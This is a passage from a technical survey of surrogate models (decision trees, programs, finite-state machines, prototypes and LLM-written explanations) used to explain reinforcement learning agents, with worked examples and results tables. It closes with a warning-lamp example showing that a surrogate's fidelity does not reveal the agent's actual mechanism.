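Suppose two states have two actions each. In the first, the Q-values are 10 and 9.9, so the weight is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$ and the surrogate's choice hardly matters. In the second, they are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10 and the wrong action loses the entire expected return. The second state counts 100 times as much as the first. If a dataset contains 1,000 states of the first kind and ten of the second, each group gets half the total weight.

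The full loop is as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and use the agent itself as the first policy.
2. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes, label every state it visits with the agent's action, and add the pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, with each pair's chance of selection proportional to $w(s)$.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new training set with CART, and make it the current policy.
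5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ trees, then return the best one.

Step 3 lets Bastani and colleagues use an ordinary tree-fitting program, because important states appear many times in the training set and the program treats each copy as a separate example. They choose which tree to keep by cross-validation, which *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) describes as validation on an additional set of rollouts. The last tree trained isn't necessarily the best, and the theory guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good.

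That theory starts from the surrogate's loss in a state, $V^{\pi}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,\hat\pi(s))$, which is the value it gives up by its choice. The average loss over the states the surrogate visits, multiplied by $T$, exactly equals the return it loses compared with the agent. The weight $w(s)$ uses the worst possible action instead of the surrogate's actual choice, so it can overstate this loss. For example, in a state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10 even if the surrogate's only mistake is to choose the action worth 9.9, which loses 0.1.

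Bastani and colleagues call their weighted version of DAgger Q-DAgger, and they prove a bound for it of $T\varepsilon$ plus a smaller term, where $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error. The factor $u$ has moved from the bound into the weights, so a surrogate that is accurate in the critical states can have a low bound even if it makes many harmless mistakes elsewhere. But the proof needs a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't extend to VIPER, which uses the same idea to train decision trees.

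Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to illustrate the effect of the weighting. The best prize, worth $T$, is just off the corridor near the left end, and the agent reaches it by walking left and then stepping down. Another prize at the right end is worth slightly less, $T - \alpha$ with $\alpha$ below 1. The surrogate "always go left" disagrees with the agent only at the step down, but it misses the prize and gets nothing. The surrogate "always go right" disagrees at almost every step and gets nearly the full return. Counting disagreements favours the first surrogate, while the Q-weighted loss favours the second. That preference is right for a controller, but weighting by Q-values can reduce fidelity to protect the return, and here it favours an explanation that is close to the opposite of what the agent does.

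### What VIPER achieved

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on several tasks. In the table, tree size counts both internal nodes and leaves.

| Task | Tree size | Tree's return | Network's return | What they verified about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 | Robustness at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 are enough | 200 (maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
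| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

In Atari Pong, the agent was a DQN that saw the screen, while the tree received a few numbers describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle. VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. A tree trained with DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to match the perfect score of VIPER's tree, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. This is the clearest evidence that VIPER's weighting helps, though it comes from one game.

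Robustness here means how much the state can change before the tree's action changes. Computing it took under three seconds per state. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, on a separately trained Pong network. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom. The tree played perfectly in 50 test episodes, but Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from there, so the flaw was specific to the tree. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by adding a node at the top of the tree and, separately, by lengthening the paddle. After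 either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The cart-pole proof covers only the first ten steps of an episode that starts almost upright, and it replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree would always bring the pole back to rest. Neither the tree nor the network it copied did this, because an agent can earn the full reward just by keeping the pole from falling. The researchers instead proved it for a tree trained to copy a conventional controller designed with a model of the cart.

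Other researchers have pointed to limits of VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that its trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly if a tree is a poor approximation of the agent, however the states are weighted. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't follow VIPER's deep trees, and lists the method as working only with discrete actions. Bastani and colleagues did fit a tree with continuous outputs for the half-cheetah, but they don't explain how they weighted its states.

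The weight also requires Q-values, which PPO agents don't have. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the action's probability, $\log \pi(a|s)$. They take this step from a variant of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness in the policy. If a network gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the agent takes the more likely one, the weight is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. With an even split, it is 0. The weight then measures how strongly the network favours one action, which may differ from how much the choice affects the return. Kohler and colleagues don't use the substitute and treat PPO agents as incompatible with Q-DAgger.

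### Advantages and fixed recordings

DAgger and VIPER both need an agent that can answer new queries throughout training. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* presents an algorithm, EXPLAIN, that uses value information but trains on a fixed set of the agent's trajectories. It relies on the advantage, the difference between an action's Q-value and the value of the state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

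If an agent always takes its best action, two actions with Q-values of 10 and 9.9 have advantages of 0 and −0.1. In a second state, where the Q-values are 10 and 0, the advantages are 0 and −10. Training pushes the surrogate away from the worse action in proportion to the size of its advantage, so it pushes 100 times as hard in the second state. EXPLAIN can also distinguish between several wrong actions, which VIPER's weight can't do. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, it pushes the surrogate hard away from only the third action.

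The surrogate is a softmax regression, which calculates a linear score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. Its parameters $\theta$ change at each step by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\,(\nabla J - \eta\,\nabla L)$$

where $J$ is the surrogate's expected advantage in the recorded states and $L$ is the squared difference between its action probabilities and the agent's. The step size is $\lambda$, and $\eta$ sets how much plain imitation counts compared with return. Without the second term, the surrogate would be free to find its own good policy and might stop resembling the agent.

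The algorithm comes with a guarantee, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{surrogate's return} - \text{agent's return} \ \ge\ \bar{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,d^2$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the expected advantage and $d$ is the greatest distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The guarantee is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 495,000, so even a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 49.5. If rewards are at most 1, the largest possible return is 100. The bound explains why the objective has two terms, but it is almost no use for judging how good a given surrogate is.

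The evidence for EXPLAIN comes from three tasks, with results plotted over six training runs. The first was an inverted pendulum with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. The training sets contained only three, five or ten trajectories from a DQN. Adding the advantage to plain imitation raised the average return and reduced its variation, presumably because the surrogate no longer had to predict which of several equivalent actions the agent would pick. The second task had 50 actions and required a car to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Plain imitation was enough for this task because small errors do little damage.

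The third task was trading a financial instrument. The surrogate was a simple rule: buy when the volume from buyers at the best price exceeds the volume from sellers, and sell when it is lower. A trader can understand and check this rule at once. It made money in a simulation without transaction costs, so whether it would be profitable in a real market is unknown. The rule may capture the agent's main tendency, but it probably leaves out much of how the agent decides, because it uses only two features and most of the agent's features mattered according to the agent's importance scores.

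*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* gives the method's main limits as the limited expressiveness of linear models and the restriction to discrete actions. Another limit is that all the training examples come from the agent's states. The advantage changes how much each disagreement counts, but a surrogate that drifts away from those states still has no examples to guide it, just like one trained by behaviour cloning.

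### Splitting the state space with the critic's help

A single linear model is often too simple to reproduce a whole policy, but several may be enough if each covers only part of the state space. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* uses the agent's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to decide where to add each linear model. The surrogate is a list of points in the state space, each with its own linear model, and in any state it uses the model of the nearest point. The regions around the points form a Voronoi diagram.

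Training begins with one point and one rule, fitted to all the recorded pairs. Each round then goes through these steps:

1. Assign every recorded state to its nearest point, and fit each region's linear rule to the agent's actions there.
2. In each region, take the states that are further from the point than a set minimum distance.
3. Have the critic estimate the Q-value of the action that the linear rule would take in each of them, and keep the states with the lowest values.
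4. Group those states into clusters, and make the centre of each cluster a new point, up to a fixed limit.

A weakness of step 3 is that the critic's estimate can be low either because the rule chose badly or because the state is hopeless whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent's action is worth 10 and the rule's is worth 6 in one state, while both are worth 1 in another. The algorithm will pick the second state first, though the rule is already as good as the agent there. VIPER's weight avoids this by subtracting one value from the other.

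The researchers tested the method on four tasks with continuous actions, using agents trained with the TD3 algorithm. Each of the 20 runs per task used 100 recorded episodes. They compared the method with a variant that places new points at random. The returns and region counts below are averages.

| Task | Agent's return | Critic-driven: return | Critic-driven: regions | Random: return | Random: regions |
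|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

Using the critic reduces the number of regions more than it improves returns. On the mountain car and lunar lander, random placement earned slightly higher returns but used two to three times as many rules. The critic gave a clearly higher return only on the walker, and even there the surrogate reached 72% of the agent's return. The researchers tuned the settings by hand for each task, so the region counts partly reflect their choices.

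A surrogate with few regions is easy to read. One mountain car surrogate had three, and near the bottom of the valley its rule for the force was $-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. At $x = -0.5$, the force is −0.64 (leftward) for a car at rest and +0.55 (rightward) for one already moving right at 0.03. The rule therefore starts the car leftward, then speeds it up as it swings back. The walker's surrogate had 117 such rules, each with 24 inputs for every joint the walker controls, and would be much harder to read.

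### What each method needs from the agent

| Method | Must the agent answer queries in new states? | What value information does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | None |
| DAgger | Yes | None |
| VIPER | Yes | Q-values for all actions, or action probabilities as a substitute |
| EXPLAIN | No | Q-values for all actions in every recorded state |
| Critic-driven Voronoi partition | No | A working critic |

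The last two methods train on recordings, but ordinary logs are not enough. EXPLAIN needs recordings that include the Q-values of the actions the agent rejected as well as the one it took. The Voronoi method needs the critic itself, because nobody can know in advance which actions the linear rules will propose.

DAgger and VIPER also need an environment where a half-trained surrogate can safely make mistakes, such as a simulator rather than a real car or hospital ward. This requirement is easy to overlook in descriptions of a method. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) turn a tree's decision path into a plain-English explanation, and describe their approach as needing only observed states and actions. It does work without the agent's network or Q-values, but they train the tree with DAgger, so the agent must still supply its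 action in states the tree reaches.

An accident investigator who has only a vehicle's log cannot query the agent, so they have to train the surrogate by behaviour cloning, the method that protects least against compounding error. They can check the surrogate's fidelity only on parts of the log held out from training.

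## Kinds of surrogate and what each can show

An investigator who has only a vehicle's log can fit a decision tree or another kind of surrogate to it. Researchers have also built surrogates as trees with equations in their leaves, short programs, graphs and sets of example screens. Some copy the agent's actions, while others copy its Q-values or memory, and a reader can learn only about what the surrogate copies.

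### Linear model U-trees

A tree that copies actions shows which action the agent would choose, but not how close the alternatives came. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, copied a DQN's Q-values instead. Their surrogate splits the state space like an ordinary tree, but each leaf holds a linear equation. They build one tree per action $a$, and the estimate in leaf $N$ is

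$$\hat Q(s,a) = w_{N0} + \sum_j w_{Nj}\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ are the features of the state. They fit the tree to one batch of data at a time:

1. Send each recorded state down the tree to its leaf.
2. Adjust the leaf's weights to bring its estimates closer to the DQN's Q-values.
3. If the leaf still fits poorly, split it on the feature and threshold that leave the least variation in Q-values within each part.
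4. Give both new leaves the old leaf's weights, and adjust them to their own data.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with CART and with M5, an older way of growing trees with linear leaves. In the results below, all three methods learned from states recorded during the DQN's training, which the finished DQN labelled with Q-values.

| Task | DQN's return | Surrogate | Mean error in Q-values | Leaves | Surrogate's return |
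|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −126.4 | U-tree | 0.47 | 621 | −154.6 |
| Mountain car | −126.4 | M5 | 0.18 | 240 | −178.7 |
| Mountain car | −126.4 | CART | 0.28 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| Cart-pole | 175.5 | U-tree | 13.8 | 658 | 145.8 |
| Cart-pole | 175.5 | M5 | 19.1 | 155 | 50.0 |
| Cart-pole | 175.5 | CART | 16.0 | 55,531 | 100.5 |

On the mountain car, M5 copied the Q-values much more accurately than the U-tree but earned a lower return. Liu and colleagues blame the training data, which include many poor actions from early in the DQN's training. M5 and CART fit all the data equally, while the U-tree fits the most recent data more closely. When they trained the U-tree on fresh episodes from the finished DQN, its cart-pole return rose slightly to 147.9, and the tree had only 416 leaves.

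A surrogate can also have a small average error and still choose the wrong action, because the choice depends on the difference between Q-values. If two actions are worth 50 and 48, underestimating the first by 3 reverses the choice, while underestimating both by 14 changes nothing. The U-tree method fits a separate tree for each action, so its errors can differ from one action to another.

A reader can use the trees to find out which features matter most. Liu and colleagues score a feature at each split by how much the split reduces the variance of the Q-values, and raise the score, at most doubling it, if the feature also has a large weight in the linear equation. In cart-pole, pole angle scores 30,542 and the velocity of the pole's tip scores 2,954, the lowest of the four features. The velocity can score low here even though the four-path tree of Vos and Verwer relies on the direction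 in which the pole is turning, because Liu and colleagues' tree predicts Q-values, while the four-path tree chooses a push. For example, a cart near the edge of the track has low Q-values for both pushes, so cart position can explain a lot of the variation in Q-values without affecting which push is better.

The trees also provide rules that show both the agent's choice and, through a Q-value, how good its prospects are. When the mountain car is moving left very slowly on the left-hand hill, the extracted rule is to push right, with a Q-value of −29.4. When it is moving left faster near the top of that hill, the rule is to push left, with a Q-value of −25.2. Pushing left lets the car climb higher before it rushes back down.

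### Soft decision trees

In a soft decision tree, the type that Coppens and colleagues trained on a Mario-playing agent, each node gives a probability of going right instead of a definite branch:

$$p_i(s) = \sigma(w_i \cdot s + b_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ holds one weight for every input. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf contains a fixed probability for every action.

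*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the training data as pairs of states and actions from the agent's own episodes. To explain one decision, a person follows its path through the tree and looks at which parts of the screen each node used.

The probabilities in a leaf usually differ from the agent's, since the agent can output new probabilities for every state while the leaf has only one set. If training minimises each leaf's prediction error, measured by cross-entropy and weighted by the chance $P_\ell(s)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$, the best probability for action $a$ is a weighted average:

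$$q_\ell(a) = \frac{\sum_s P_\ell(s)\,t(a|s)}{\sum_s P_\ell(s)}$$

The tree is trained to reproduce the target $t(a|s)$ in state $s$. Suppose two states are equally likely to reach a leaf, and the agent's probability of jumping is 0.95 in one and 0.35 in the other. If the targets are the agent's probabilities, the leaf predicts 0.65, which is wrong for both states. If the targets are the recorded actions, and the agent jumped only in the first state, the leaf predicts 0.5, the share of states in which the agent jumped. This doesn't show how strongly the agent preferred jumping in either state.

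A deeper tree has more leaves, so each leaf averages over fewer states. Gajcin and Dusparic report that greater depth raised the soft tree's reward in the Mario game but made its paths harder to understand, and that the tree didn't match the agent's performance. Every node also combines all the inputs, so even a short path can be hard to put into words. Kontogiannis and Vouros (2023), in *XDQN*, question the readability of soft trees for structural reasons.

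### Programs found by guided search

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses short programs as surrogates. The task was to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS, using 29 sensors to control steering and acceleration. There are too many possible programs to search them all, so a person first supplies a "sketch", a grammar that limits the form the program can take. The sketch for TORCS allowed if-then-else branches that switch between standard feedback controllers.

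The search, called Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), uses a trained neural network as a guide:

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Find several programs that fit the sketch and act much like the network, and start from the one that earns the highest reward.
3. Let the program drive a lap, and record what the network would have done at each point.
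4. Try programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their numbers to bring their actions closer to the network's on all the recorded data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is the idea behind DAgger. Without it, the search found no program within 12 hours that could finish a lap. The search also failed without the sketch. Without the network, it produced a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

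One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the sensors, engine speed $r$ and the car's position on the track:

$$3.97\,(g-r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=t-4}^{t}(g-r_i) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1}-r_t)$$

The target engine speed $g$ is 0.44 if the car is very near the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. Suppose the target is 0.44 and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40. The formula gives 0.16, a gentle acceleration. If the speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term lowers the result to about −0.33, which keeps the engine from overshooting. A driver or engineer can work through such cases by hand and see that the program ignores the other 27 sensors.

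The programs were slower than the network, taking 62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. But they drove more smoothly and coped much better with faults. When Verma and colleagues blocked the two sensors half of the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network only 21. The programs also finished races on four tracks not used in training, while the network crashed on all four.

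These results show that the program drives well but is a poor copy of the network. Somebody who studied the program would wrongly expect the network to steer smoothly and to finish on a new track. NDPS uses the network mainly to guide its search for a program with a high reward, and Verma and colleagues describe their work as replacing the network with readable code. As a result, surveys classify NDPS inconsistently. Gajcin and Dusparic list it as a post hoc surrogate, while the ProtoX paper discussed below counts it among models that are readable from the start.

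### Finite-state machines from an agent's memory

All the cart-pole surrogates so far choose an action from the current state alone. An agent with a recurrent network also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. For example, a cart-pole agent that could see the pole's angle but not its velocity would have to remember earlier angles to work out which way the pole was turning.

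Koul, Greydanus and Fern turn such an agent into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each memory state has a single action attached. They group the network's continuous memory values and its observations into a limited number of codes, then record which memory code follows which. With $m_t$ for the memory state and $o_t$ for the coded observation, the machine is

$$m_t = \delta(m_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \lambda(m_t)$$

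where $\delta$ is a table of transitions and $\lambda$ a table of actions. A person can draw it as a diagram of circles and arrows. If every arrow out of a circle leads to the same next circle, the machine ignores what it sees at that point and follows a fixed routine. An action tree can't show this, because it has no memory.

Saulières reports that in some environments a small number of memory states and observations is enough to represent the policy. In those environments, the diagram may be short enough to read in full. The method needs access to the network's memory, so by the earlier convention it counts as distillation, even though it produces a stand-in for the agent. The grouping can also merge two memory values that later lead to different actions, so the machine still needs testing against the agent.

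### Abstract policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes a surrogate that helps explain an agent's action by showing where it is likely to lead. The surrogate groups similar states into abstract states and shows how the agent moves between them under its policy. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next abstract state depends only on the current one.

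A graph for cart-pole might contain the abstract state "leaning right and falling", with the action "push right". Suppose the pole starts turning back in 95 of 100 recorded steps out of this abstract state, and the episode ends in the other five. A person could then explain the push by its usual result.

Topin and Veloso build the graph from an agent's value function and a set of observed transitions. Their method is for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The transitions can come from the agent's training, when it was still trying out other actions, and the value function can come from any training method. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the method measures each feature's importance to decide which states belong together.

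*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also summarises the main test, which measured the size of the graph rather than fidelity or return. The graph grew only linearly as the number of states grew exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million states, so linear growth makes a big difference to whether anyone can read the graph. But the evaluation was purely computational, and people may not understand even a small graph.

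The 95% in the cart-pole example is also an average over the group. The pole may always recover when it leans by 5 degrees and often fall when it leans by 11, so a reader can't tell from the average how likely it is to recover in a particular state. Labels also affect how easily people can understand the graph. Saulières describes a later policy graph by Domenech i Vila and colleagues that defines its states with logical statements, so that people can understand what each node means.

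### Prototypes for agents that see images

Trees and programs work best with meaningful features, and a single pixel means very little. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead explains an action by comparing the current screen with example screens called prototypes. If Mario jumps in front of a pipe, the explanation might be that the scene resembles earlier ones in which he jumped over a pipe or a hole.

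ProtoX first learns a numerical code for each screen, in which screens have similar codes if they occur close together in time and the agent took the same action. A further layer then adjusts the codes so that scenes can also count as similar when they look different but call for the same action. The similarity between a screen and a prototype at distance $d$ is

$$\text{similarity} = e^{-0.05\,d}$$

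At a distance of 10 the similarity is 0.61, and at 40 it is 0.14. For each action, ProtoX multiplies each prototype's similarity by its weight for that action and adds up the results. It predicts the action with the highest total. During training, it regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest real screen, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture.

Ragodos and colleagues trained ProtoX by behaviour cloning on 30,000 recorded state-action pairs per game. An investigator with suitable recordings could use this method without access to the agent or the game. They tested fidelity on 10,000 further pairs, and separately on "flip points", where the agent's action differs from its previous one.

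| Game | ProtoX | ProtoX at flip points | Unreadable network trained the same way | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% | 95% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% | 98% | 42 |
| Super Mario 1-1 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 17 |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 95% | 89% | 99% | 12 |

The second column is the harder test, because a surrogate can score well on the first just by repeating an action that lasts for many frames. ProtoX did worse at flip points in three of the four games, though it still predicted most of them. Its overall fidelity was at most 6 percentage points lower than that of the unreadable network.

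Using features that Ragodos and colleagues extracted by hand, VIPER agreed with the same agents only 45% of the time on Pong and 31% on Seaquest. In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, VIPER's Pong tree got a perfect score. The results don't contradict each other, because the agents and features were different. VIPER also aims for return, while ProtoX aims for fidelity. Ragodos and colleagues say they aren't concerned with how well their surrogate would play.

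Ragodos and colleagues also tried using ProtoX to find the fault in a Mario agent they had trained, which never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. For the moment before the collision, ProtoX's closest prototype was a scene from the start of the level with nothing in the way. They covered parts of the prototype, measured how the similarity changed, and found that it depended mostly on the sky. They concluded that the agent looks only at the sky. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures what ProtoX's similarity score depends on and never queries the agent.

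With prototypes, the reader has to work out what two scenes have in common. In Seaquest, the agent fires at enemies before they appear on the screen, so some prototypes show a submarine shooting with no enemy in view, which only somebody who knows the game would understand.

### A surrogate that becomes the agent

The surrogates so far come after the agent's training. Kontogiannis and Vouros instead train theirs alongside a DQN and then let it take over. A DQN normally learns with the help of a second network, the target network, which is an older copy of itself. After an action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the DQN moves its Q-value toward

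$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')$$

In XDQN, the surrogate replaces the target network in this formula. Every nine episodes, the program fits the surrogate to the DQN's latest Q-values, and the DQN then learns from the surrogate's estimates. When training ends, the program discards the DQN, and the surrogate chooses the actions.

Once the surrogate replaces the network, XDQN's explanations are no longer purely post hoc. They describe the model in control, even if the surrogate and the discarded network disagree about an action. Saving each version of the surrogate also lets people see how the policy changed during training. However, XDQN doesn't help with an agent that already exists, and large errors in the surrogate can spoil the DQN's training.

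Kontogiannis and Vouros tested XDQN on air traffic over Spain. Each of about 6,700 daily flights was an agent that could delay its departure to avoid "hotspots", places and times with more flights than controllers can handle. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Day in July 2019 | Hotspots left (DQN) | Hotspots left (XDQN) | Average delay in minutes (DQN) | Average delay in minutes (XDQN) | Surrogate's agreement with its network |
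|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 88% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 82% |
| 14 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 91% |

The days began with 79 to 100 hotspots, so both methods removed most of them, though XDQN removed slightly fewer. However, it is unclear whether the XDQN figures measure the surrogate's performance. Kontogiannis and Vouros define this measure as the performance of the network trained with the surrogate's help, but they say elsewhere that the surrogate chooses the actions during testing. They also present XDQN as not needing a trained agent to start from, yet their experiments began with a network pretrained on several days of traffic, including 5 and 8 July.

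The bigger problem is that the surrogate is hard to read. It was a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, here up to 45 levels deep. Kontogiannis and Vouros concede that this structure is very difficult to explain. Users instead get a list of how much each of the 81 features contributed to a Q-value. When the agent chose a two-minute delay for one flight, the main features included the sectors of the flight's first and last hotspots. Kontogiannis and Vouros also tried trees with linear leaves, like those of Liu and colleagues, but these failed completely at the task.

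### Putting a tree's path into words

In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fit a decision tree to an agent's behaviour. They give GPT-4 the path that the current state follows through the tree, along with a description of the task and a few examples. GPT-4 then writes an explanation, which most people would rather read than a list of thresholds, and can answer follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues caution that the path contains rules the agent "may" have reasoned with, because the tree only approximates the agent.

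The task was a simulated search and rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. In the first study, 32 people saw ten situations each and chose the more helpful of two explanations. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to a fixed template filled in from the same path. They didn't prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. In a follow-up, five people could also chat with GPT-4 about four situations. They found the chat useful mainly when the agent behaved badly.

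People can prefer an explanation without understanding the agent better, so the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people predict what the agent would do. Twenty-nine people watched part of an episode, predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations based on the tree's path as with no explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these explanations and the human expert's, though this time people clearly preferred the expert's.

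The study also compared the path with a simpler input, a handful of recorded states and actions. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the path-based explanations, which suggests that explanations based on the simpler input left people worse off than no explanation. Yet people rated the two about equally helpful. Some said in interviews that an explanation that didn't fit this agent could still be valid for another. People also couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

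The path gave the language model information that it couldn't guess. GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents would put rescuing first, but some agents explored every room before helping anyone. When both strategies would lead to the same action, GPT-4 named the right strategy for these agents 90% of the time with the path and never without it. The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues had a known correct answer to check against. But a tree can probably copy such rules more easily than it can copy a neural network, so the explanations may be less accurate for trained agents.

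A path also covers only one decision. When an agent that put rescuing first was one step from its current goal, such as reaching a room or clearing rubble, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path, whose rules for the current action give little information about the next one. For agents that explored first, though, the figure was 80%. And if a path doesn't mention a nearby victim, the tree may simply have predicted the action without using that feature. In an example from the 2023 paper, GPT-4 suggested, perhaps wrongly, that the medic might have failed to consider the victim.

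| Surrogate | What it copies | Access needed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model U-tree | Q-values | Recorded states and the agent's Q-values for them | How good is each action here, and which features affect its value? |
| Soft decision tree | Actions | Recorded states and actions | Which parts of the screen lead to this action? |
| Program (NDPS) | Actions, as a guide to a high reward | A simulator and answers to new queries | What short rule can do a similar job? |
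| Moore machine | Memory and actions | The network's memory | What does the agent's next action depend on besides the current observation? |
| Abstract policy graph | Actions and the transitions that follow | A value function and recorded transitions | What usually happens after this action? |
| ProtoX | Actions | Recorded screens and actions | Which earlier scenes does this one resemble? |
| XDQN | Q-values | Control of the agent's training | Which features contribute to the new controller's choice? |
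| Tree path in words | Actions | Recorded behaviour, plus queries if DAgger trains the tree | What might be the reason for this action, in plain English? |

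## Why an explanation of a surrogate is not an explanation of the agent

People study a surrogate to learn about the agent it copies. Milani and colleagues point out that the explanation describes the approximation and not the original policy, even though surrogates can reach reasonable fidelity and performance. They make a similar point about finite-state machines built from an agent's memory. The agent acts as if it were following the machine, but it doesn't work that way internally. Vouros objects that mimicking bypasses the deep network, so it is unclear how well the surrogate reflects the agent's control logic.

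Some practitioners have run into this problem. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who regularly use explanation tools for reinforcement learning. One of them, who had used decision trees to explain agents in games, found the explanations useless for simple moves ("Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B") and obviously wrong for sophisticated ones. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, and Wu and colleagues used them to motivate their own tool. They blame the limited capacity of surrogates, but a bigger tree would solve only part of the problem, because a surrogate can match every action the agent takes and still give the wrong reason.

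### Many mechanisms, one set of choices

Any model that reproduces an agent's choices can serve as its surrogate. If several mechanisms would have led to the same choices, the data can't show which one the agent has. A fidelity score can't either, because a copy of any of these mechanisms would get the same score.

Often the mechanisms agree only in the recorded states, and querying the agent in other states would tell them apart. But two mechanisms can also agree in every possible state. For example, one agent could follow the hand-written cart-pole rule by calculating $3\theta + \dot\theta$ at every step and pushing right if the result is positive, while another could look up the push in a huge table filled in with the same rule. No test of their choices could tell them apart, but they would respond differently to further training, since changing the 3 to a 4 alters the push in many states,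 while changing one table entry alters it in only one.

### The warning lamp

Imagine a warehouse robot that has to brake for obstacles. It receives the distance to the nearest obstacle and the state of a warning lamp. In 1,000 recorded states, the lamp is lit exactly when an obstacle is within 5 metres, which happens in 300 of them. The agent uses only the lamp, braking when it is lit and driving on when it is off.

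A tree that splits on distance at 5 metres predicts all 1,000 actions correctly. So does a tree that splits on the lamp, so the fitting program could return either. If it returns the distance tree, that tree's fidelity is 100%, and recording a million more states under the same conditions wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

Flipping the lamp in every state, while leaving the distances unchanged, makes the agent drive on in the 300 states with an obstacle nearby and brake in the 700 with a clear path. The tree doesn't use the lamp, so its actions stay the same, and its agreement with the agent falls from 100% to zero.

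| Claim based on the tree | Is it true of the agent? |
|---|---|
| In the recorded states, the agent braked whenever an obstacle was within 5 metres | Yes |
| It will go on doing so while the lamp works | Yes |
| It uses the distance reading | No |
| It will brake for an obstacle if the lamp is broken | No |
| It would be safe to remove the lamp | No |

The claim "the agent brakes because an obstacle is near" is harder to judge. A nearby obstacle does lead to braking, but only through the lamp. An engineer who read the tree might remove the lamp to save money, and the robot would then never brake.

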